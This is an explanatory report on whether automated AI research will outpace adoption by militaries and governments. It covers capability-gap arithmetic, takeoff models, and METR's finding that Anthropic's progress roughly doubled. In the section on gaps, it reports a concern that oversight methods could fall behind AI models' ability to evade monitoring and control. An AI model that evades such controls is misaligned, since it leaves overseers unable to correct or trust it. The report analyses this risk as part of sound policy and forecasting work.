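# Would automated AI research outrun adoption by militaries and governments?

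## What does it mean for AI research to outrun adoption?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own models to write code, run experiments and sometimes decide which experiments are worth running. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. Under full automation, AI systems would run the whole process without needing human researchers. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. The aim of the work is a better frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Armed forces and government agencies want such models too, but they adopt new technology slowly because they have to write a requirement, find the money, sign a contract, test the product, train staff and confirm that the use is legal.

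The claim that research will outrun adoption is roughly that automated research will make frontier models improve faster than they do now, while militaries and governments will keep adopting new models at about the speed they adopt other technology. The gap between the AI that exists and the AI they use would therefore grow until it exposed them to dangers they could not handle or gave power to whoever was ahead of them.

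### Three claims in one

Research speeding up, adoption failing to keep pace, and the difference mattering for security are separate claims. Each could be true without the others.

Automating AI research speeds it up in the relevant sense only if models improve faster as a result. Fist and colleagues point out that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, because computing power runs short or because each further gain takes more effort than the last. There is some evidence of acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

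Whether adoption keeps pace depends on how fast research moves as well as how fast militaries and governments adopt its results. An army that halves the time it needs to field new software can still fall further behind if research has tripled its speed. Adoption can also be slow for reasons unrelated to automated research. Steckler (2026), who has served as an Army aviation officer, recounts in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* how the US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025.

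The security claim is the hardest of the three to make precise, because a large gain on some measure of capability may add very little to security. Steckler reports an official's figures for the speed of American targeting: fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once the military had added Anthropic's Claude to the same system. In his judgement, the bombing of Iran that used this system still struggled to produce favourable strategic results. A force without the system would have been far behind on targets per day, but it is unclear how much that would have hurt it. Conversely, even if frontier models stopped improving tomorrow, a state that had adopted the existing ones throughout its forces might still have a serious advantage over a state that had not.

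### From invention to regular use

Arguments about the speed of AI often go wrong because people are talking about different stages. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI will change society gradually, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention. A better legal research tool built on that model is an innovation, or "product development". Diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

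An institution adopts a technology when it regularly uses it in its real work. This is stricter than the usual meaning because trials and mere access don't count. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across many users and institutions. For example, one law firm can adopt a research tool while the profession barely changes.

Each stage is measured differently. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan lists benchmarks for models, studies of uplift for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later period when organisations restructure around the technology. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so 2x means twice as fast. Someone reading benchmarks and someone reading productivity statistics can therefore reach opposite views of how fast AI is moving, even if both read their data correctly. Surveys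 can also mislead because they tend to count people rather than hours. Narayanan cites a figure, now some years old, that 40% of American adults used generative AI, and compares it with an estimate that the technology assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The Pentagon's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, shows why access to a chatbot is not the same as adoption. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the "velocity of adoption" as unprecedented and counts 1.7 million active users. The Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, says only that more than 1.6 million of its personnel "have used" the platform, which could include people who tried it once. In May 2026, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* reported 1.3 million users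 and 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 prompts per user since the launch in December. The tasks are mostly administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Some offices have surely adopted the tool in the full sense, with staff who draft documents with it every day and whose work would suffer without it, but the user count doesn't show how many.

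Adoption also varies in depth. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) distinguishes between individual employees using assistants to do their current tasks faster and institutions changing how they work, such as by automating a whole process or altering how officials reach decisions. Her examples of deeper adoption include a financial regulator whose systems continuously scan for signs of market manipulation and a cybersecurity agency that tests for vulnerabilities around the clock. These would need new data systems and new lines of responsibility, which access to a chatbot does not provide.

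### Delay in months, gap in capability

Two quantities measure how far behind an institution is. The adoption delay is the time between a capability existing and the institution using it in its real work. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the best AI that exists and the AI that the institution actually uses. The delay is in months and the gap is in whatever unit measures capability, and a simple formula connects them:

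capability gap = rate of progress × adoption delay

Suppose that an agency has an adoption delay of 18 months, and that capability is measured on a numerical scale such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for comparing models over time. The rates below, 15 and 29 points a year, are for illustration, but their ratio is close to the 1.9 that the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* for the recent speed-up of Anthropic's models on an index of this kind.

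| Rate of progress | Adoption delay | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 18 months | 22.5 points |
| 29 points a year | 18 months | 43.5 points |
| 29 points a year | about 9 months | 22.5 points |

The agency in the middle row still has an 18-month delay, but it is now nearly twice as far behind. Vaintrob makes the general point that when progress accelerates, a fixed delay leads to a growing gap in capability. To stay only 22.5 points behind, the agency has to cut its delay to 22.5/29 of a year, or a little over nine months.

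The multiplication assumes a steady rate. If the rate rises, the gap widens gradually, because it equals the progress the frontier made during the delay. Six months after a jump from 15 points a year to 29, the agency's gap is 29.5 points (a year at the old pace plus half a year at the new one). It is 36.5 points after twelve months and reaches 43.5 after eighteen. An institution could therefore notice little in the first months of a large acceleration.

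The formula also understates the gap because it measures it on the day a new tool comes into use, and the gap then grows until the tool is replaced. If the agency in this example keeps the same model for another year while the frontier moves at 29 points a year, the gap will reach 72.5 points. How often an institution can update its tools may therefore matter as much as how quickly it can buy them.

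The length of the delay also depends on when it is considered to start and end. Companies use their own models before they sell them, which is called internal deployment, and Mowshowitz stresses that the unreleased models are stronger than the public ones. A delay measured from a model's public release leaves out the time it spent inside the company. The delay also continues after people get the newest product if they keep using an older part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

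The index summarises results on benchmarks, which mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so its points don't measure military usefulness. A lead of 20 points might be decisive for finding flaws in software but almost useless for a small drone, which can't carry the computers that a frontier model runs on. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on the small devices that drones can carry than in the laboratory. There is also no reason to think that a gap of 45 points is twice as dangerous as one of 22.5. The formula shows how a delay turns into a gap, but the harm that follows has to be worked out case by case.

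### When only part of a process gets faster

Could the agency get from 18 months to nine by using AI on its own paperwork? That depends on how much of the 18 months is paperwork. For a process only part of which gets faster, the arithmetic is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs in which only some parts can run on many processors at once.

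If six of the agency's 18 months go on drafting and reviewing documents, so that p is one third, and AI makes this work ten times faster, the six months shrink to 0.6 and the total falls to 12.6 months, an overall speed-up of about 1.4. Even if AI did this work instantly, the process would still take 12 months. AI could cut the total to nine months only if it could take over work that makes up at least half of the original delay.

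Research is subject to the same limit. If a laboratory's experiments spend most of their time waiting for scarce chips, an AI that writes the code in seconds speeds up the research by much less than it speeds up the coding. Which side of the argument the formula supports therefore depends on the size of p in each place. It is probably larger in a company that rebuilds its own workflow every few months than in a ministry that needs a vote of the legislature to move money between budget lines.

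The value of p can change, though. The formula assumes a fixed set of steps that happen one after another, but officials can shorten the delay without AI by running two steps at the same time or abolishing one. Steckler expects that a total war with a power such as China would reduce most of the barriers to military adoption, but not all of them, because factories and supply chains take time to build even when the need is urgent.

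Two camps disagree on these questions. The normal-technology camp, led by Narayanan and Kapoor, holds that the main bottlenecks are regulation, organisations and human habits, so AI will affect society gradually even if its capabilities advance rapidly. The other camp, whose best-known text is the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects automated research to lead within a few years to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which would transform the world soon afterwards.

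### Which gap?

People who warn about "the gap" may mean any of three gaps, and a policy that closes one can leave another unchanged or widen it.

One gap is between AI companies and their own government. Vaintrob argues that it will tend to widen in the United States, because companies get the newest models first, gain experience that makes the next round of adoption easier, and lose ground to competitors if they delay. The government may then be unable to follow what the companies are doing, let alone regulate it. Fist and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a leading company keeps for itself models far better than any the public can use, and gains an advantage in fields such as cyber operations or persuasion.

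The gap between two states depends on the difference between their adoption delays. Two rival armies that both lag the frontier by 18 months have no gap between them, however far ahead the companies get. If both can draw on the same frontier models, but one takes 18 months to adopt them and the other takes 12, the slower army trails by 7.5 points when progress runs at 15 points a year and by 14.5 when it runs at 29. Faster research thus enlarges the quicker adopter's advantage. Steckler draws here on two scholars of military innovation. Michael Horowitz holds that the speed of adoption depends on an organisation's ability to change itself as well as on money, and Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology, not merely by inventing it.

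The last gap is between an institution's use of AI and its oversight of it. A ministry or a company can deploy a model before its testers, lawyers and auditors have learned to check what it does. Fist and colleagues worry that much faster progress could widen this gap inside AI companies, leaving the methods for monitoring and controlling models further behind the models' ability to evade them. An army anxious to catch up with a rival could create the same gap deliberately by cutting its testing to save time. Steckler thinks this might not save time, because soldiers are less likely to use a system they don't trust. He wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight instead of removing them.

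## How could automated research speed up AI progress?

Unlike most work that AI does, AI research produces better AI. If a company's next model is a better researcher than its current one, the model after that may arrive sooner or be a larger improvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. He predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", which is still the usual name for the extreme version. How close AI progress comes to that extreme depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to make.

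### One round of the loop

Suppose researchers suspect that a new mix of training data would make a model better at long tasks. They write code to prepare the data and train a small model on it, start the run, fix whatever crashes, compare the result with that of an older mix and decide what to try next. The company uses the ideas that work to train its next large model, and that model then helps with later experiments.

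Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineers' tasks and scientists' tasks in their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Engineers implement and monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets computing power. At the time, AI helped most with engineering. An employee of one company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

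AI took over this work gradually. Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. AI can now carry out the whole research cycle on some small problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to work on the open question of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. They did better than human researchers, though the problem suits them because progress on it is measured by a score.

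People who model automated research usually treat coding separately from research taste, which is skill at judging which ideas are worth trying and at learning from the results. Better coding lets a laboratory run more experiments, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which matters a lot if there aren't enough chips to try everything. Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, thought current models could do much of the coding but often failed altogether to come up with interesting hypotheses. He added that they might not need to if a brilliant human could hand each idea to many automated junior researchers.

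### The AI Futures Model

The best-known model of this process, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is built around the same split. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The model has three stages, and the first two each end at a milestone.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that would let a company with no human coders get as much coding done as it would with its human coders and no AI. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. At that point AI research is fully automated. In the third stage, the AI systems improve themselves until they approach whatever limits intelligence has, or until progress stalls for lack of chips.

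One reader discussed the model with its builders and posted a summary of the equations underneath. The core of it is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

"Compute" is computing power. Experiment throughput is how much experimental work the company gets through, which depends on coding labour and chips. Software efficiency is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute, the model's main measure of capability, is the amount of compute that today's methods would need to train an equally capable AI. As effective compute rises, AI gets better at coding and develops better taste, which raises research effort and so increases effective compute further. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder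 to find, so software would improve more and more slowly if research effort stayed constant.

### From 2x to 20x

The 2025 version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this method because changing a single parameter, which sets how much the trend speeds up, could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

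Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer a simpler rule based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so they subtract one and assume that the remainder doubles at a fixed interval:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that an Automated Coder would provide 20x, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19 and reach the Automated Coder level. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would take 15 months.

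All three inputs involve a good deal of judgement. Kokotajlo's 2x for present uplift is a compromise between a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4x, and a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The forecasters reached 20x by lowering the fuller model's median of 32x, because they thought the model left out some inefficient but workable ways of using AI.

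The doubling time has the weakest basis. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was ahead of the company's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The two surveys also aren't very comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

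Changing one input at a time shows which of these guesses matter:

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 months |

Much depends on whether Anthropic's staff are right about how much AI helps them today, and on whether the doubling continues at all. Whether an Automated Coder means 20x or 32x makes little difference by comparison.

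### Why faster coding need not mean equally fast progress

A 20x uplift in coding would speed up AI progress by less than 20x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of overall progress, roughly what METR had just estimated at Anthropic, and works backwards to how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software accelerates, it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software in turn takes both labour and experiments. She assumes these matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for some uncertainty in the starting figures, she estimates a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

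Under the same assumptions, software would improve twice as fast if researchers did everything four times faster. If software accounts for half of progress, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. An AI that sped up only coding would speed up overall progress by less.

The shortage of chips for experiments is the main limit on how much automated research could speed up AI progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts it among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. Nobody knows how tight the limit is. According to the reader's summary of the AI Futures Model, the modellers' 90% interval is that unlimited coding labour would make research 2 to 201 times as fast as normal. At the low end of that range, the Automated Coder would be useful but would not speed up research dramatically.

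Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, as Cotra points out, and each one after that takes more work. In the past, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. Ball writes that ten times as many researchers might increase annual efficiency gains tenfold, double them, or raise them by only 20%. In his most pessimistic case, there are no extra gains to find, and companies merely get the same ones earlier.

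A better training method can't speed up further AI research until a company has trained a model with it. Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training a system from scratch takes months, although they think workarounds could still permit a runaway feedback loop. The AI Futures Project originally left this delay out of its model. It began to simulate training runs in August 2026, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model. Halstead suspects that the model still omits other steps that must happen in sequence, so he gives a 25% chance that these would make the progression from Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything take at least six months.

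Data could be scarce too. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland lengthens his forecasts in case it doesn't. Finally, training works best where success is easy to check. Fist and colleagues warn that gains on tasks such as mathematics problems may not carry over to work with no clear right answer. Much of research taste is hard to check because it can take months to learn whether a research direction was good.

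### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses one number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement compound from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1, for example because companies are buying many chips.

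The AI Futures Model has a more specific version of this condition. Suppose that AI has fully automated research, the supply of chips is fixed and only research taste is still improving. Let m be the number of times taste doubles whenever effective compute doubles. Software efficiency (S) then grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β). The loop accelerates if m is larger than β, because improvements in taste outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down if m is smaller. Each doubling of research uplift takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

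The December 2025 median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months in the newer model and 17 in the older one. But these estimates are very uncertain, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations. Even when they got slower, AI often reached superintelligence within several years, because companies keep adding chips in the full model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden were more bullish, putting about 60% on a software intelligence explosion fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% on it fitting in more than ten.

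Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines as AI being able to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Automated researchers might only offset the rising difficulty of the work, keeping capabilities on their present trend. That might still matter a great deal if growth in chips or staff were about to slow. On that trend, however, an army's capability gap would grow only if its adoption slowed.

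In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers describe how an acceleration could fizzle out. Data or chips could run short, or AI might become good at improving algorithms, or at research, without getting correspondingly better at other things. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and the whole argument depends on this.

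### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI self-improvement is real but that friction reduces its gains. He says an explosion requires that models can keep improving their successors, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that friction doesn't build up along the way. He expects AI to automate engineering and basic model research, and he thought 2026 would feel like a huge step, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

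His main objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model that scores better isn't necessarily more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill. He says that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He also saw similar great excitement during his PhD about AutoML, which automated the search for model designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

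Lambert also doubts that companies can use ever more agents well. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once. Some people can manage 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and he expects AI managers to hit the same limit soon. Similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions. The intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments would therefore still limit progress. Human leaders will also still argue over which projects get the chips, though he considers this a minor obstacle.

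Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, an effect he called the "complexity brake". Lambert thinks that automated laboratories will be very good at making incremental gains but may not find the new paradigms, such as models that learn continually, that would keep progress accelerating.

The modellers had already taken some of this into account. In the AI Futures Model, 10,000 coders working in parallel contribute only about as much as one working 100 times faster, and extra coding helps less and less as chips run short. The model's fastest scenarios come from better research taste, so they don't depend on finding work for hundreds of thousands of agents. Lifland adds that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms soon after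 automation speeds up research. He has been skeptical of claims about the limits of current methods because AI has already passed so many supposed limits.

The remaining question is whether AI can acquire the intuition that Lambert thinks only the best researchers have. The August 2026 update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. This is serious evidence against him, but the tasks had checkable answers, and he would expect AI to do well on those. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic also surprised his opponents. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to one that large by November. The acceleration doesn't refute Lambert either, because he expected a burst of rapid progress and warned that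 the bottom of an S-shaped curve feels like an exponential.

### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

The participants in CSET's workshop ran into the same difficulty. They kept talking past each other, and Toner and colleagues concluded that they had different pictures of how automation works:

- AI does a growing share of the research, the productivity boost rises from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and beyond, and capabilities explode.
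- AI does a growing share of the research, but the results aren't good enough to drive further improvement, so capabilities level off early.
- AI automates some activities but not others, and Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up.
- Each time AI takes over a task, further progress turns out to need some new human contribution. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

Early on, these scenarios would look much alike, because in all of them AI does more of the work each year. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can also both explain away evidence against their view. When the workshop met, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those who expect a plateau could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, and those who expect an explosion could take it as a problem with the software around the model, which better tools would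 soon fix. If AI automates more research tasks, those who expect an explosion see the feedback loop speeding up, while those who expect a plateau see companies finishing the tasks that are easy to specify and check before progress stalls.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing them and finally to setting research strategy. They also suggest watching whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. But there may be little data on the later stages until shortly before full automation.

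Participants also disagreed about whether an AI able to automate AI research would be good at most other things too. Some thought this was obvious. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do much in fields such as manufacturing or biomedicine. AI companies are well placed to collect data about their own research, but much less able to collect data about other people's work. If the second group is right, large effects outside an AI company would lag behind full automation inside it, and governments would have some time to respond.

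## Is AI research already speeding up?

AI research is very probably speeding up at Anthropic, and AI is probably the main reason. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026. The evidence that the whole industry is speeding up is weaker, because much of the apparent acceleration may come from one company catching up with its rivals and then overtaking them.

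### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Lorica points out, however, that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

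The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly models' scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that they have since risen about 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR settled on "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the study.

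A year of fast progress can come from a steeper trend or from a single jump. If a new, larger model adds 14 points at once and progress otherwise continues at 15 points a year, the total for that year is 29 points, but the next year's is 15 again. Mowshowitz concedes that the scores of public models alone could be explained this way, with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared and no other change in the trend. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they continue along the steeper line.

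In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI below 2. Brinsa reports that the company hedged more in a private version. The central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded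 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. As a company about to sell shares, Anthropic benefits from seeming to move fast, but it also has reason to stay below a safety threshold that it set for itself.

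### Is AI the cause?

Models can improve faster for reasons other than automation, such as more chips or better training methods. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change at Anthropic. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a part when progress first picked up in late 2025. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone speeds up progress by about 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7x.

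Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep out information that could help other developers. Cotra says the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, and Mowshowitz says it includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. The 80% is best treated as an informed guess from people who have seen much more of the evidence than anyone else outside the company.

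The most interesting objection is that the same thing had already happened at OpenAI, without coding agents. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. The argument goes roughly as follows:

- In 2024, the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast as before. Nearly all of this came from OpenAI, which had started to train "reasoning" models with large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark).
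- Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Theirs came in late 2025, was about the same size and was just as sudden.
- Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because agents were too weak at the time.
- Each company has therefore sped up about twofold once, and Anthropic's acceleration may just be the reasoning speed-up arriving late.

This explanation fits the public data well, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation requires that the company didn't begin to train such models on a large scale until some months later. That isn't implausible, but the public scores can't confirm it, because they only show when a trend changed and by how much, and both explanations predict a twofold change at about that time.

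The explanations differ more in what they imply about future progress. A better training method should raise the rate of progress once, after which the rate stays roughly level, as OpenAI's did. If AI is causing the speedup, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. A year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Even if nostalgebraist is right, progress at Anthropic has sped up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that people who doubt AI's contribution have to explain the speed-up in some other way. The obvious alternative is that a given amount of research effort now yields more improvement than it used to, which would also strengthen any feedback loop once AI takes over the research.

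### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more dramatic figures than METR's. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, or accepts into its shared codebase, and that the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in a baseline period that began in 2021. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after it filed to go public.

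These figures are probably accurate, but it isn't obvious what they imply for research. An AI could write 80% of a company's code by writing the easiest 80%. The 52x speedup is a result on one test, where success is easy to measure and the original code presumably had plenty of inefficiencies. Anthropic's engineers have surely removed most of the inefficiencies from the code that trains its real models.

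The eightfold increase in code is harder to dismiss. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more researchers get done overall if they merge eight times as much code. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

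A toy version of such a model shows how much depends on the value of a line. Suppose that code and everything else matter equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of each:

research output = √(useful code × everything else)

With eight times as much code and everything else unchanged, output grows to √8, or about 2.8, times its previous level. But if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has grown 2x. If half of the remaining code is for small programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand and that add almost nothing to output, the growth is about 1.4x. Both kinds of inflation are likely when code takes almost no effort to produce, and neither can be measured from a count of merged lines.

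Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them, but they are bad at judging this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial in which experienced software developers thought AI was making them faster when it made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may not have become much better at judging their own speed.

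Company surveys have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which cited a staff survey as evidence that its models couldn't yet automate research. The reviewers thought the survey showed little either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". These flaws could have hidden an acceleration as easily as exaggerated one. In a note on its own survey, METR (2026) still defends the method as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, since it is cheap and some questions are very hard to study any other way. METR's survey has separate questions about speed and the value of what people produce, which is sensible because someone who does a trivial task ten times faster may just do more trivial tasks.

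In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be just as happy to give up AI completely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought that very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models, which she found plausible. Her estimate of 4x to 9x applied to the start of an acceleration, and she guesses that sustaining the faster pace now takes about 10x.

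The agreement between 10x and 12x is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's figure is extremely sensitive to METR's. Under her assumptions, if software accounts for half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast and labour to be nine times as productive. If the overall pace is only 1.4 times as fast, which is within the range of METR's results, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour has to be only about three times as productive. Staff who report 12x would then be overestimating their uplift by a factor of about four.

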